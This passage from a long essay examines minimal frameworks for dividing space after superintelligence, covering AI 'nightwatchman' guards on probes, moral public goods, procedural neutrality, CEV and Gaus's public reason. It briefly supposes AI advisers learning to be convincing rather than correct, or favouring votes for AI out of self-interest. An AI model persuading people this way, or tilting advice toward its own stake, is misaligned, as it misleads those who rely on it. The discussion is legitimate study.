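The strongest reply is that there are possibilities between these two. Engineers might build an AI that follows published instructions, including one to obey the law. Changing those instructions would take the agreement of safety staff, company boards and governments, many of whom own property and would want to protect it. Ownership might then survive because nobody had the opportunity to abolish it. This is plausible for a slow and closely supervised transition like the one in *AI 2040*, but less so for a race. It also suggests that whoever could amend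 the instructions would have the power to divide space, and ordinary shareholders might have no say.

For founders, the sceptics' argument is a reason to settle how claims will be enforced before spending much effort on how to distribute them.

### Guarding property across light years

The *AI 2040* supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Police on Earth can respond after a crime, but if somebody seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would have little reason to attempt a rescue. Forethought has developed the nightwatchman idea, which takes its name from the minimal state that Nozick defended.

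In its version, the nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone else in the colony, and every probe that left would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would enforce a few rules: respect property, do not destroy the universe, and do not cause suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties, and perhaps collect taxes. Within those limits, colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

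Enforcing even a short code would require extensive monitoring. The nightwatchman would have to watch for superweapons and unauthorised launches, and might need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. Forethought accepts that installing a nightwatchman would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad could block moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could affect every colony at once, but varied designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. The proposal also depends on strong guarantees that the system would enforce nothing beyond its code, and without them even its proponents would probably oppose it.

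Even the short code leaves hard questions of value unanswered. According to a commenter on *AI 2040*, the supplement acknowledges that torture and slavery are difficult to define, and that doing so requires first knowing what a negative experience is. The commenter asked why the delegates in the story do not have their AI systems solve moral philosophy before negotiating a treaty about the cosmos. AI Futures Project agreed that people should mostly hand such problems to the AI systems by that point, but said it had wanted to illustrate what a solution might look like. It added that making AI good at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default.

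### Many small owners and moral public goods

Equal and secure ownership has a drawback that its supporters seldom mention. People may care about some outcomes wherever they occur, such as preventing suffering in distant colonies or creating flourishing lives. These outcomes are moral public goods, because when one person funds them, everyone who shares the concern benefits. Paul Christiano discussed the problem in a 2020 essay, and a small model shows how it arises.

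Suppose 1,000 units of resources are divided equally among some number of owners. Each owner gets value equal to the natural logarithm of what they spend on themselves, plus 0.01 for every unit that anyone spends on the moral good. An owner acting alone spends up to 100 units on themselves, the point at which one more unit would add only 0.01, and spends anything beyond that on the moral good.

| Owners | Each owns | Each keeps | Total for the moral good |
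|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 800 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000, with a 90 per cent tax | 1 | 0.1 | 900 |

With 1,000 owners, nobody gives anything, although all of them care. Yet each would prefer the tax, which lowers the value of their own spending by about 2.3 but raises 900 units that are worth 9 to each of them. No owner can get this result by giving individually, because one person's unit achieves almost nothing.

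The model is not a good argument for having one owner, because a single owner gives 900 units only if that owner happens to care about the moral good. A framework that relied on this would make the whole future depend on one person's character. The tax is not neutral either, since an owner who cares nothing for the moral good loses 90 per cent of their resources and gets nothing in return. Owners may also disagree about what is good, and one may see another's moral project as a waste or even an atrocity.

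Owners could instead sign conditional pledges, in which each promises to give 90 per cent if enough others do the same. Nobody would be forced to sign, but people can still hold out in the hope that enough others will sign without them. Somebody would also have to check that distant owners keep their pledges, which is one reason Forethought wants nightwatchmen to be able to enforce contracts.

Founders could reserve part of space for shared moral purposes before distributing the rest, so that nobody has to give up something they already own. Creating the reserve after the division would be harder, because it would require either a tax or the agreement of billions of owners. Founders would still have to decide how large the reserve should be, who may use it, and for what.

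## The objection that minimalism undermines itself

Founders who set aside part of space for shared moral purposes openly make a value judgement, but so do founders who let the first arrivals keep what they find or give votes only to humans, even if they write nothing down. According to the self-undermining objection, this defeats a minimal framework, because people were supposed to accept the framework on the grounds that it was neutral.

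1. The framework's defenders say that it settles no questions of value.
2. Every framework answers some questions even where its text is silent, such as who counts as a member and what happens when people have agreed on nothing.
3. Some of these answers depend on judgements of value.
4. The framework therefore settles some questions of value, and its defenders describe it wrongly.
5. The framework is legitimate only because it settles no questions of value.
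6. The framework is therefore not legitimate.

The inconsistency version of the objection stops at step 4, and defenders can answer it by describing their proposal more carefully. The justification version continues to step 6 and is much more damaging, because a more careful description would leave people with no reason to accept the framework. This version depends on the word "only" in step 5, since it would not defeat a framework with another source of legitimacy.

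Founders might admit that the questions need answers and leave them to a fair procedure, such as a vote. The regress version of the objection is that they would still have to choose the procedure, and choosing it fairly would take another procedure, which they would also have to choose. At some point they must adopt a rule that no earlier rule selected.

### Ely and Tribe on the democratic process

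American constitutional lawyers argued about a similar problem in the 1970s. The US Constitution contains vague phrases such as "equal protection of the laws", and unelected judges use them to strike down legislation. If judges interpret these phrases according to their own values, it is hard to see why those values should prevail over the voters'. The legal scholar John Hart Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-Reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, proposed that judges leave values to elected politicians and check only that the political process is working. He argued that judges should protect political speech and the right to vote, because people who are shut out of politics cannot use their votes to change that. He also wanted judges to look closely at laws that burden minorities whose support politicians do not need. Ely developed the theory in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980).

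Ely expected critics to call participation a value too, and he answered them in a footnote. He wrote that protecting participation differs from declaring a particular good too important to leave to voters. If critics still called it a value, he would reply that judges should enforce this one because the Constitution is mainly about it, enforcing it supports representative democracy, and judges are well placed to do so since they stand outside politics. He thus conceded most of the inconsistency version of the objection and answered the justification version by offering other grounds for judicial enforcement.

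Laurence Tribe attacked the theory in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). He pointed out that some of the Constitution's most important commitments, such as religious liberty and the abolition of slavery, are not about process. He also argued that nobody can say what a fair process requires without a theory of what people are owed. Burglars, for example, are a minority that will always lose the vote on burglary laws, yet hardly anyone thinks judges should protect them. To explain why burglars differ from a persecuted religious minority, a judge needs a view about which conduct deserves punishment.

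All three of Ely's reasons refer to a constitution that already existed and that most Americans accepted, in a country with a settled territory, citizens and courts. The founders of a new framework would have no such document to appeal to, so they would have to defend the value of participation directly.

### Whether people can agree on procedures alone

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire gave a more general argument for concentrating on procedure. People with incompatible moralities will never agree on how to distribute wealth, he thought, but they can agree on fair ways of settling disputes. On this view it is reasonable to insist on being heard, but fanatical to insist on winning. Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), argued that agreement does not divide so neatly. (He is not the G. A. Cohen who criticised Nozick on property.)

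Cohen imagines a country with several religions where everyone accepts a democratic process that includes universal suffrage and free political speech. The country then amends its constitution to require worship on Sundays. Opponents can still vote, stand for office and campaign for repeal, so the process is intact. But people who believe God commands them to worship on another day could hardly have consented to a process that might realistically produce this result. A constitution that protects worship is therefore easier for everyone to accept than one that leaves worship to the voters.

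A defender of pure procedure might answer that a divided country should require a very large majority for any law about religion. Cohen replies that this "gives away the game" because it depends on a substantive judgement. The only reason to treat religion differently from parking is that people have an especially important interest in fulfilling what they take to be their religious duties.

He finds two further links between procedure and substance. People who accept a process open to all adults as equals cannot consistently argue, within that process, that some adults' interests count for less. The reasons for wanting a hearing in politics also support freedoms outside politics, because the convictions that may compel a person to speak about public affairs may equally compel her to pray, paint or publish on unrelated matters.

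Cohen accepts that moral disagreement reduces what people have in common, but he sees no reason why all the procedures should survive and all the substance disappear. It still seems obvious that substance should drop out first as disagreement grows, because agreeing on procedure takes less than agreeing on both. Cohen replies that as mathematicians disagree more about what counts as a proof, they will share fewer theorems, but they will never end up sharing theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones.

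Cohen claims only that if people can agree on procedures, they can agree on some substance too. He notes that a nihilist could accept this connection and conclude that people can agree on neither. That conclusion is easier to resist in the democracies Cohen had in mind than in a framework for the whole world, where some governments reject the idea that adults should have an equal say in politics. His argument shows that founders cannot avoid disputes about value by relying on procedure, but they may still be unable to agree on the values they need.

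### Rawls and Habermas

In 1995 *The Journal of Philosophy* published an exchange on the same question between John Rawls and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) reports that Habermas objected to the priority Rawls gave liberal rights over democratic self-government, and doubted that Rawls's veil of ignorance was a properly impartial way to choose principles. Habermas wanted philosophers to describe fair procedures of discussion and leave citizens to settle the substance themselves.

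Habermas meant "substantive" as a criticism, but Rawls accepted the label. *Rasprava Habermas-Rawls* (1996), a Croatian article on the debate, says he defended his theory as one of substantive justice. *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure* (Gledhill, 2011) explains that Rawls followed Joshua Cohen in arguing that the justice of a procedure depends partly on the justice of its outcomes. Rawls added that Habermas's own procedure would reliably produce reasonable results only if the discussion met certain ideal conditions, and that those conditions are substantive. A purely procedural standard of legitimacy would also let injustices accumulate until the procedure no longer deserved anyone's support.

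Habermas replied that Rawls had misunderstood him. By a procedure he meant a practice of argument whose results people can presume to be rationally acceptable, not a neutral way to settle conflicts between interests. Gledhill agrees that Rawls misunderstood Habermas, but also agrees with Rawls that Habermas's procedure has substantive content, because it relies on the value of autonomy, meaning that people have an equal say in making the rules they live under. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) argues that theories that derive justice from an imagined contract face a dilemma: they are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural.

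Habermas counts a rule as valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. Founders who used this test would still face the boundary problem, because they would have to decide whether digital minds are among those affected.

The exchange is of limited help in designing institutions. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, a review of Habermas's book of that name, points out that his procedural view allows judges to strike down laws, and that Ronald Dworkin's substantive view does not require it. But Habermas's objection to rights that come before democracy is stronger if machines enforce those rights. Citizens can reinterpret a right through argument and new judges, but an AI trained to preserve the founders' understanding might prevent that for centuries.

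### Asking an AI to work out what people want

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an unusually ambitious form of deferral. He argued that a superintelligence, which might one day be able to take over the world, should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) rather than its programmers' own moral views. CEV is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". His reason, close to that of procedural minimalism, was that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

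Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the wishes of humankind, so animals, digital minds and people not yet born would count only to the extent that the extrapolated humans cared about them. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of posthumans, people so changed by technology that they are no longer fully human. If humanity on reflection prefers to stay as it is, posthumans may never exist unless the designers have given them a say in advance.

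Baum argues that the designers of any AI that follows society's views must make three choices before it starts: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The AI cannot make these choices for them because any method it used would already contain answers, as when men decided by vote whether women could vote.

Deciding who has standing is hard even among humans. Elections exclude people under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population. Some people would also exclude murderers or those with extreme antisocial views, but ideas about who is unfit have changed greatly over time.

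How people's views are measured can change the answer even when everyone agrees whose views count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated yearly discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Depending on which study it relied on, an AI might save resources for later generations or spend everything now. Similarly, watching a driver who cares about the environment but drives fast gives a different result from asking her what she values. Extrapolating people's views would still leave designers to specify whether the AI should imagine people reflecting alone or in groups, and for how long.

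Aggregation remains a problem even if an AI knows exactly what everyone wants. Suppose nine people rank three policies on settling other stars.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Settle now | Wait | Never settle |
| 3 | Never settle | Wait | Settle now |
| 2 | Wait | Never settle | Settle now |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the nine settle now. In a run-off between the two most popular policies, the two people who wanted to wait switch to never settling, which wins five to four. If the AI compares the policies in pairs, waiting wins, because it beats settling now by five to four and never settling by six to three. The AI could not learn which method to use by studying the nine people more closely, unless they also agreed about methods. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might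 outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. That is plausible, but it is itself an aggregation rule, and a large majority might reject it.

Supporters of CEV can reply that people's wishes may converge once everyone is well informed. If they converged completely, it would hardly matter who counted or how the AI combined their views. Baum accepts this for aggregation, but says that designers cannot count on consensus. CEV is meant to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is a sensible precaution, but someone must still decide how much agreement is enough and what happens where there is too little. If the AI then does nothing, the people who already hold property and power keep them.

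An AI that follows society's views also gives people a reason to change society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers how people might exploit such an AI. According to a summary by Baum's organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they could even use fertility policy or genocide to change who makes up society. The summary also says that ethics is needed to tell harmful influence from legitimate persuasion. This brings back the judgements that following society's views was supposed to avoid.

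Designers may also make these choices without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that work on aligning AI with human values tends to combine different people's values, often only implicitly. (This Baum is Kevin Baum, a different researcher.)

### Who claims to settle nothing

Few minimalists make the claim that the inconsistency version of the objection targets. Nozick says openly that his framework is fixed as voluntary. MacAskill lists conditions that a viatopia should meet. Even Hampshire, who thought agreement should be limited to procedures, held that five practices are unjust in any society: slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes. Ackerman came closest to making the claim when he tried to derive equal shares from neutrality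 alone, and Dworkin's criticism shows why the derivation fails.

The claim to neutrality is more common in looser talk about letting people decide later. People who make it can defend it by distinguishing two senses of neutrality. A rule is neutral in effect if it helps no way of life more than another, and almost no rule is. It is neutral in aim if nobody adopted it to favour one way of life. A law that makes everyone drive on the right inconveniences people used to driving on the left, but it does not imply that they live badly.

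This defence works where people mainly need some common rule and care less about which one it is, but it does not work for membership. A rule that excludes digital minds needs a reason, and every serious candidate is controversial: that the minds feel nothing, that their feelings matter less, or that human control justifies the harm to them. Founders could adopt the rule without stating their reason, but the minds would still be excluded.

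The inconsistency version is therefore correct about several unavoidable questions, but it mostly refutes a claim that careful minimalists do not make. It is still a useful warning. Founders who tell the public that their framework is neutral will be less inclined to explain the choices built into it, and people who lose by those choices will have nothing specific to argue against.

### Other grounds for a minimal framework

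The justification version of the objection succeeds against procedural minimalism, the view that a framework's legitimacy rests on its procedures alone. To answer it, founders must give some other reason for accepting their rules. Three reasons seem most promising, and each supports only some of the rules.

Founders could defend a temporary limit on copying digital minds by arguing that it would be easier to reverse than a population explosion, without claiming that the limit is neutral. This is a real reason, and it applies to people with very different values. But it only accounts for how hard mistakes are to correct, not how bad they are. For example, a ban on votes for digital minds is easier to reverse than a grant of votes, because the new voters could defend their status. But if digital minds can suffer, the ban harms them for as long as it lasts, and founders must also judge whether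 that harm is acceptable.

Broad acceptability is closer to what Rawls had in mind. A rule then needs no neutral origin, as long as people with different moral views can each endorse it for their own reasons. Freedom of worship does well by this standard, as Cohen's example suggests. Habermas objected that Rawls did not clearly separate whether people accept a principle from whether it is justified. The difference matters because people can accept unjust arrangements for centuries, especially when nobody consults the victims. Acceptability also depends on who exists when a rule is drafted. If founders wrote a rule about digital minds before any existed, everyone might agree with it, since no digital minds could object.

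Founders could also argue that their framework prevents catastrophe. Hampshire thought that people with opposed moralities all recognise murder, starvation, enslavement and torture as great evils, and need fair procedures to avoid these evils. This argument is probably the hardest to reject, and founders can make it without pretending that the framework is neutral. But suppose the chance of a ruinous war is 20 per cent with no framework and 5 per cent under either of two frameworks, one that divides the asteroids equally and one that gives them to whoever arrives first. Preventing war is then a strong reason to adopt one of the two frameworks, but it does not help founders choose between them.

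Founders who used all three grounds would have a different argument for each part of their framework, and someone could reasonably accept the ban on war while rejecting the division of asteroids. This is less convenient than a single argument for the whole, but easier to correct, because showing that one rule is unjustified would not undermine the others. Founders might add that their framework settles less than its rivals, but the dispute would then be about how to compare frameworks.

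### Where the regress stops

Suppose 100 delegates are choosing a voting rule. Sixty want decisions by simple majority, and forty want every change to need two thirds. If they start with simple majority, a proposal to raise the threshold gets forty votes and fails. If they start with the two-thirds rule, a proposal to lower it gets sixty votes and also fails.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if people voting under it would not replace it. Both rules are self-stable, so the delegates could stop the regress at either. But self-stability gives them no reason to choose one over the other, and the outcome depends entirely on which rule they happened to start with.

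Habermas's approach has a similar limit. Gledhill explains that, for Habermas, people can use a procedure of discussion to question the procedure's own assumptions. This is better than a procedure that forbids such challenges, and its founders don't have to get everything right. But the participants in the first discussion decide which assumptions to question, so people excluded by the starting rules depend on a participant to raise their case.

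The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the chain of higher rules in a legal system ends with an ultimate rule that officials follow in practice and that no further law makes valid. This explains how a framework can exist, but it gives someone who would have preferred a different ultimate rule no reason to accept the framework.

The regress applies equally to rivals of minimalism, since a dictator or a church would also need some right to choose. It therefore doesn't make a minimal framework worse than others, but it does mean that procedures alone cannot fully justify one. A delegate who wants simple majority must eventually give a reason such as "it does not favour the existing arrangement over the alternatives" and argue that this matters, and her opponent will answer that stability matters more.

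### Letting superintelligent advisers answer first

If these questions are hard, founders could try to build AI that answers them better than people do. The commenter who wanted the delegates in *AI 2040* to have moral philosophy solved before they negotiated over space argued that AI systems good enough at philosophy to define torture could probably solve most of its other important problems with slightly more time.

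The same commenter doubted that the advisers would be good at philosophy in the first place, since the scenario seemed to treat this ability as an automatic result of superintelligence. AI Futures Project shares that worry but hopes that people may make progress on the problem before superintelligence arrives, since in the scenario many of them have access to roughly human-level AI for years beforehand.

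Progress in philosophy would be hard to recognise. Engineers can test a bridge design, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, but there is no comparable test for an argument that digital minds deserve the vote. If developers train an AI on people's reactions to its arguments, it may learn to be convincing whether or not the arguments are correct. Agreement among several AI advisers would be better evidence, but not if they all learned from the same data or their developers copied one another's methods.

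Founders who want to wait for better advice also need rules for the waiting period, which in the scenario runs from 2030 to 2040. During that time somebody owns the chips, somebody enforces the limits, and people keep copying whatever AI systems the rules allow. Advisers who arrive in 2040 could recommend changes to all this, but the people they advise would already have gained or lost from it.

Choosing an adviser is itself an early decision of the kind minimalists hoped to postpone. Suppose one company trains its AI to give great weight to individual property, another trains its AI to give more weight to equality, and the founders ask both how to divide the asteroids. If the answers differ, the founders must decide which to trust before they can use either. They would also have to tell the adviser whose interests to consider, which is Baum's question of standing. The adviser might also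 have a stake in the question of digital minds. An AI that recommended votes for AI might be right, but its recommendation would be hard to trust. It would also be hard to trust an AI that recommended against them if its owner wanted free labour.

AI advisers could still help with narrower tasks, such as predicting who would gain and lose under each rule, finding deals that negotiators had overlooked and pointing out contradictions in a draft. People could check much of this work afterwards. Founders could also ask advisers from rival developers the same questions and examine any differences in the answers. If the advisers agreed on every fact about a proposed rule but still disagreed about whether to adopt it, more computing power would be unlikely to settle the disagreement, and the founders would have to choose and give their reasons.

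## The reply that a framework need only settle less than its rivals

Comparative minimalists admit that their framework settles questions of value, but reply that every alternative settles more. This gives up the claim attacked by the inconsistency version of the objection. They answer the justification version with a new argument, that people should accept the thinnest framework that works because it overrides the fewest convictions and leaves the most room to correct mistakes.

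Comparative minimalists compare only frameworks that would keep order, because otherwise having no framework at all would settle the least. They also need a way to tell which of two such frameworks settles less.

### Three measures of settling less

Let S(F) be the set of answers that hold under a framework F, including those its text never mentions. By one measure, A settles less than B if S(A) is a proper subset of S(B), meaning that B settles everything A does, in the same way, and at least one more question.

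| Framework | War | Asteroids | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Illegal | Equal shares | Open |
| B | Illegal | Equal shares | One state church |
| C | Illegal | Shares in proportion to existing wealth | Open |

A settles less than B, but neither A nor C settles less than the other, because each contains an answer about asteroids that the other lacks. Inclusion is therefore only a partial order, which ranks some pairs and not others. Since every framework contains an answer to each unavoidable question, one can settle less than another only if they share all of those answers. With five unavoidable questions and three possible answers to each, there would be 3^5 = 243 thinnest frameworks, none of which settles less than another.

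Inclusion is still a strong argument against thick frameworks. Anyone who proposes B has to explain why people should not adopt the same framework without the church. But this argument supports moving from B to A, not to C, so anyone who prefers C needs another reason.

The dispute over the *AI 2040* epilogue is a real example. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* strongly agrees with the epilogue's universal rights but wants to stop people from selling their shares of space. A right to sell also settles the question, though a ban may look thicker because it adds a rule. If sales are allowed, somebody must protect the buyer's title when the seller's descendants want the galaxy back.

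Counting rules instead of comparing sets of rules would rank every pair of frameworks, but the ranking would be poor. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) makes this point about coercion. A country with many traffic lights and freedom of conscience interferes with more acts than a country with neither, but it would be wrong to call it more coercive. To rank frameworks sensibly, founders would have to weight each rule by its importance, which requires a view about what matters.

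Reversibility measures how much people can still change. Let R(F, b) be the number of other arrangements that people could reach from F at a cost of no more than b. Suppose these are the costs of changing how a society divides asteroids:

| Change to | Cost if the society began with equal shares | Cost if it began with existing wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | – | 60 |
| Shares by existing wealth | 10 | – |
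| Common ownership | 40 | 70 |
| A new auction | 45 | 50 |

If the society can afford a cost of 45, it can still move to three alternatives after equal shares, but to none after a division by wealth. The figures are invented, but the asymmetry is plausible, because small owners can sell their shares at any time, while large owners will resist giving theirs up. We can therefore use reversibility to rank some frameworks that we can't rank by inclusion.

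However, the ranking depends on the budget. With a budget of 70, both starting points leave three alternatives. The ranking also depends on how people list the alternatives, since a framework that fixed the form of government but allowed 1,000 flag designs would leave more options than one that fixed the flag but allowed two forms of government. Founders can avoid such absurd results only by deciding which options are worth keeping.

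One can measure a framework's acceptability by counting the reasonable views whose holders could reject it. A lower count means the framework settles less that people dispute. But the count changes if someone divides one view into five, and it depends on which views are reasonable. The most developed theory of this kind avoids the counting problem by allowing only rules that no reasonable person rejects.

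### Gaus's test

The philosopher Gerald Gaus set out this theory in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He wanted to know how people who disagree deeply can make moral demands on one another without some of them simply giving orders. *Précis*, his summary of the book, describes "Members of the Public", moderately idealised versions of real people, who judge proposed rules by their own values. A rule is eligible only if every one of them prefers it to having no rule on the matter. If they all prefer one eligible rule to another, the other is eliminated. In a review of the book, Matthew Lister (2011) adds that people may not support a rule merely because they know it will privilege them.

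Andrew Lister reproduces an example of Gaus's in which four people rank four proposals, from best to worst.

| Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | A | A | A |
| C | D | B | B |
| No rule | No rule | D | No rule |
| D | C | No rule | C |

Betty and Doris would rather have no rule than C, and Alf would rather have no rule than D, so only A and B remain. Three of the four people prefer A to B, but Gaus holds that no rule left in the set is better than any other from an impartial standpoint.

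He expects people to settle on one through coordination. Suppose ten states are choosing between two eligible rules for dividing asteroids. Each state gets 2 if it follows the rule it prefers, plus 1 for every other state that follows the same rule as it does. If six states start with one rule and four with the other, each of the four gets 5 by staying with its favourite and 6 by switching, so all four switch. If the states start five against five, each gets 6 by staying and 5 by switching, so the split persists.

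Gaus thinks the process that selects a rule needs no justification of its own, because everyone has reason to accept whichever rule emerges. Matthew Lister asks why the same reasoning would not justify choosing by democratic vote. Gaus resists this because people disagree about voting procedures. Lister's question matters for founders because, without a vote, the outcome would depend on who happened to move first. A state that every other state needs as a trading partner could probably determine the outcome by announcing its choice early.

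### Where the baseline returns

A rule passes Gaus's test by being better than no rule, so the result depends on what happens without one. According to Matthew Lister, Gaus calls this default "blameless liberty" and holds that only the rule needs justification. Suppose most people would prefer either equal shares or an auction to an unregulated race for asteroids. If one reasonable person sincerely believes that people should own whatever they are first to develop, and prefers the race, neither proposal passes. The fastest company then takes the asteroids, and no one has to justify that outcome to the people who lose by it.

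The result also depends on which questions people consider together. Andrew Lister calls this the "zoom" problem. Suppose everyone prefers property rights to none, but some reasonable people reject taxes that redistribute wealth. If people consider the two questions separately, property passes and redistribution fails. If they consider them together, the options are property with redistribution, property without it, and neither. Both systems with property then pass, because everyone prefers each of them to having no property rights, and voters may choose between them.

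The same thing happens with digital minds. Considered alone, a law that gives them votes and a law that excludes them both fail, because some reasonable people object to each. Either law passes if founders attach it to a ban on war, because almost anyone would accept it to avoid a war.

Gaus proposes treating two questions as separate only if every reasonable person can answer them separately. Someone who thinks that property is legitimate only with a safety net cannot judge property without also considering the safety net. Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, which a person can rank in 24 ways, and Andrew Lister shows that only eight of these rankings allow separate answers. Under Gaus's test, everyone must consider the questions together if even one reasonable person holds any of the other 16.

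An option that nobody wants can change the outcome. Suppose the Left ranks property rights with redistribution first and property rights without it second, and the Right reverses these. Both rank having neither last. Each side can decide on property rights and redistribution separately, so only property rights without redistribution passes. Now add a fourth package, in which a state redistributes whatever people possess but protects no property rights. Both sides rank it last. The Left now favours redistribution only where there are property rights, so it can no longer decide the two questions separately. Everyone has to consider whole packages, and property rights with redistribution passes too.

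Gaus expected the test to favour a limited state with strong property rights, and thought that a strongly redistributive state would be more coercive. Egalitarians can reply, as Hale did to Carver, that protecting untaxed wealth also takes force. The test cannot settle this dispute unless there is already a way to measure coercion.

Andrew Lister concludes that reasonable people will disagree about which rules pass the test, so it cannot serve as a threshold that laws must meet. He would instead apply it to the reasons people give for laws. That is more workable, but reasons everyone accepts may support several ways of dividing resources, as Dworkin argued against Ackerman.

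### Forethought's nightwatchman

Forethought's "A nightwatchman on every probe", published on 26 August 2026, suggests that its proposal may be "close to the minimum amount of lock-in necessary to avoid catastrophe." It compares the proposal with rivals that would settle much more. In one, probes turn everything they reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. In another, a wise AI makes every important decision in each star system.

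Each probe's superintelligent guard would enforce the short code on property, the destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering. Forethought derives this code from dangers that a single colony could create and others could not correct afterwards. Colonists racing to claim resources might burn up stars to launch more and faster probes, although Forethought is unsure how much this would waste. A reckless colony might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever do this deliberately. A cruel colony might cause far more suffering than factory farming does, and its neighbours might be unable to intervene.

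These dangers grow with the number of colonies. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, about a hundred would. The code would therefore apply to everyone who settles another star.

| Question | What the code would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Nobody may seize what belongs to someone else | Who owns each star to begin with |
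| New minds | Nobody may create astronomical suffering | How many minds people may create, and whether new minds get shares or votes |
| Non-members | No colony may opt out | Whether anyone owes objectors compensation |
| Defaults | Colonies govern themselves in everything the code does not cover | Which further prohibitions apply, and whether there are taxes |
| First moves | No potentially dangerous probe may leave without a guard | Who may launch first, and what people may take within the Solar System |

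The code regulates how colonists live least of all. They could choose almost any religion, economy or form of government, and contracts between star systems would bind only people who asked for enforcement. The launch rule would allow some exceptions in principle. Forethought notes that very slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, would pose no threat, though nobody yet knows exactly where the danger begins.

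The property rule settles much more than its length suggests. Forethought thinks that if defending a star is easier than attacking it, colonies could live without much fear of conquest. The rule would then mainly protect claims to stars that nobody has reached yet, and somebody would have to draw up those claims before the guards could enforce them. One version of the code might protect equal shares for everyone, and another might protect shares bought with wealth from before superintelligence. Both would prevent the same catastrophes, and neither would settle a subset of what the other settles. Forethought's claim to be near the minimum could therefore be true of both.

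Forethought describes the proposal as a platform for many systems of government, and says that the best mix of democracy, markets and AI advice for allocating space remains "very open". But space has to be allocated before the code takes effect, or the guards will protect whatever the first settlers have taken.

The code leaves an equally large gap about new minds. Forethought suggests that "everyone" might vote to add prohibitions, and calls who gets to vote another important question. If digital minds could vote, mass copying in one colony could change the rules for every other. Votes would also arrive slowly, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages, and the last version of the code to reach them would be final for them.

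The framework offers the least to people who object to its surveillance. Forethought accepts that the surveillance would make the future worse for some people, because it conflicts with certain ideas of freedom, privacy and self-determination. The rule against destroying the universe can be justified to them in the same way as any rule against killing bystanders. But the danger of vacuum decay doesn't justify property claims or taxes for public goods, which need a different argument.

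To limit the loss of privacy, the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster could then no longer spread between galaxies, but the guards would also stop preventing suffering within them. Whoever chose the date would have to weigh that suffering against the value of privacy.

Forethought thinks people should not trust any present government with such power, and its support depends on guarantees that the guards would enforce only the code. A guard that did so would protect an unfair division as reliably as a fair one.

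### Choosing among thin frameworks

A minimalist might reply that the choice among thin frameworks hardly matters, because people would reach the same conclusions from any of them if they had enough time and good advice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this is unlikely. People agree today about health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. But as technology improves, a life designed for maximum pleasure will look less like one designed to satisfy a person's preferences, so even slight differences in values could lead people to want very different futures.

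The essay is more hopeful about trade between groups with different values. For example, a majority with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to a minority who want as much well-being as possible, and both could think the result nearly perfect. But what groups can gain by trade depends on what they hold, so the initial division would still matter after the reflection was over. Founders therefore need a way to choose among thin frameworks, and there are at least four candidates.

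Equal division might serve as a focal point that ends the haggling, even if nobody has proved it fair. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who must coordinate without talking tend to choose whatever stands out, such as splitting a sum of money in half. But an equal split would work this way only if the parties already agreed on what to count and on whether the equal shares go to states or to people. Existing borders and property also stand out, and the people who benefit from them will find them the more obvious choice.

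Founders could also choose as if they did not know who they would be. Laboratory groups that tried this mostly chose a guaranteed minimum income, but the experimenters had told them which positions were possible. Suppose a society will contain 100 humans and 900 digital minds. Under one framework, each human gets 50 and each digital mind gets 5. Under the other, everyone gets 20. Someone sure to be human prefers the first. Someone equally likely to be any of the 1,000 expects 9.5 from the first and 20 from the second. Using the method therefore requires already having an answer to the membership question and an attitude to risk. It is also unclear how the method should treat minds that would exist under only one of the frameworks.

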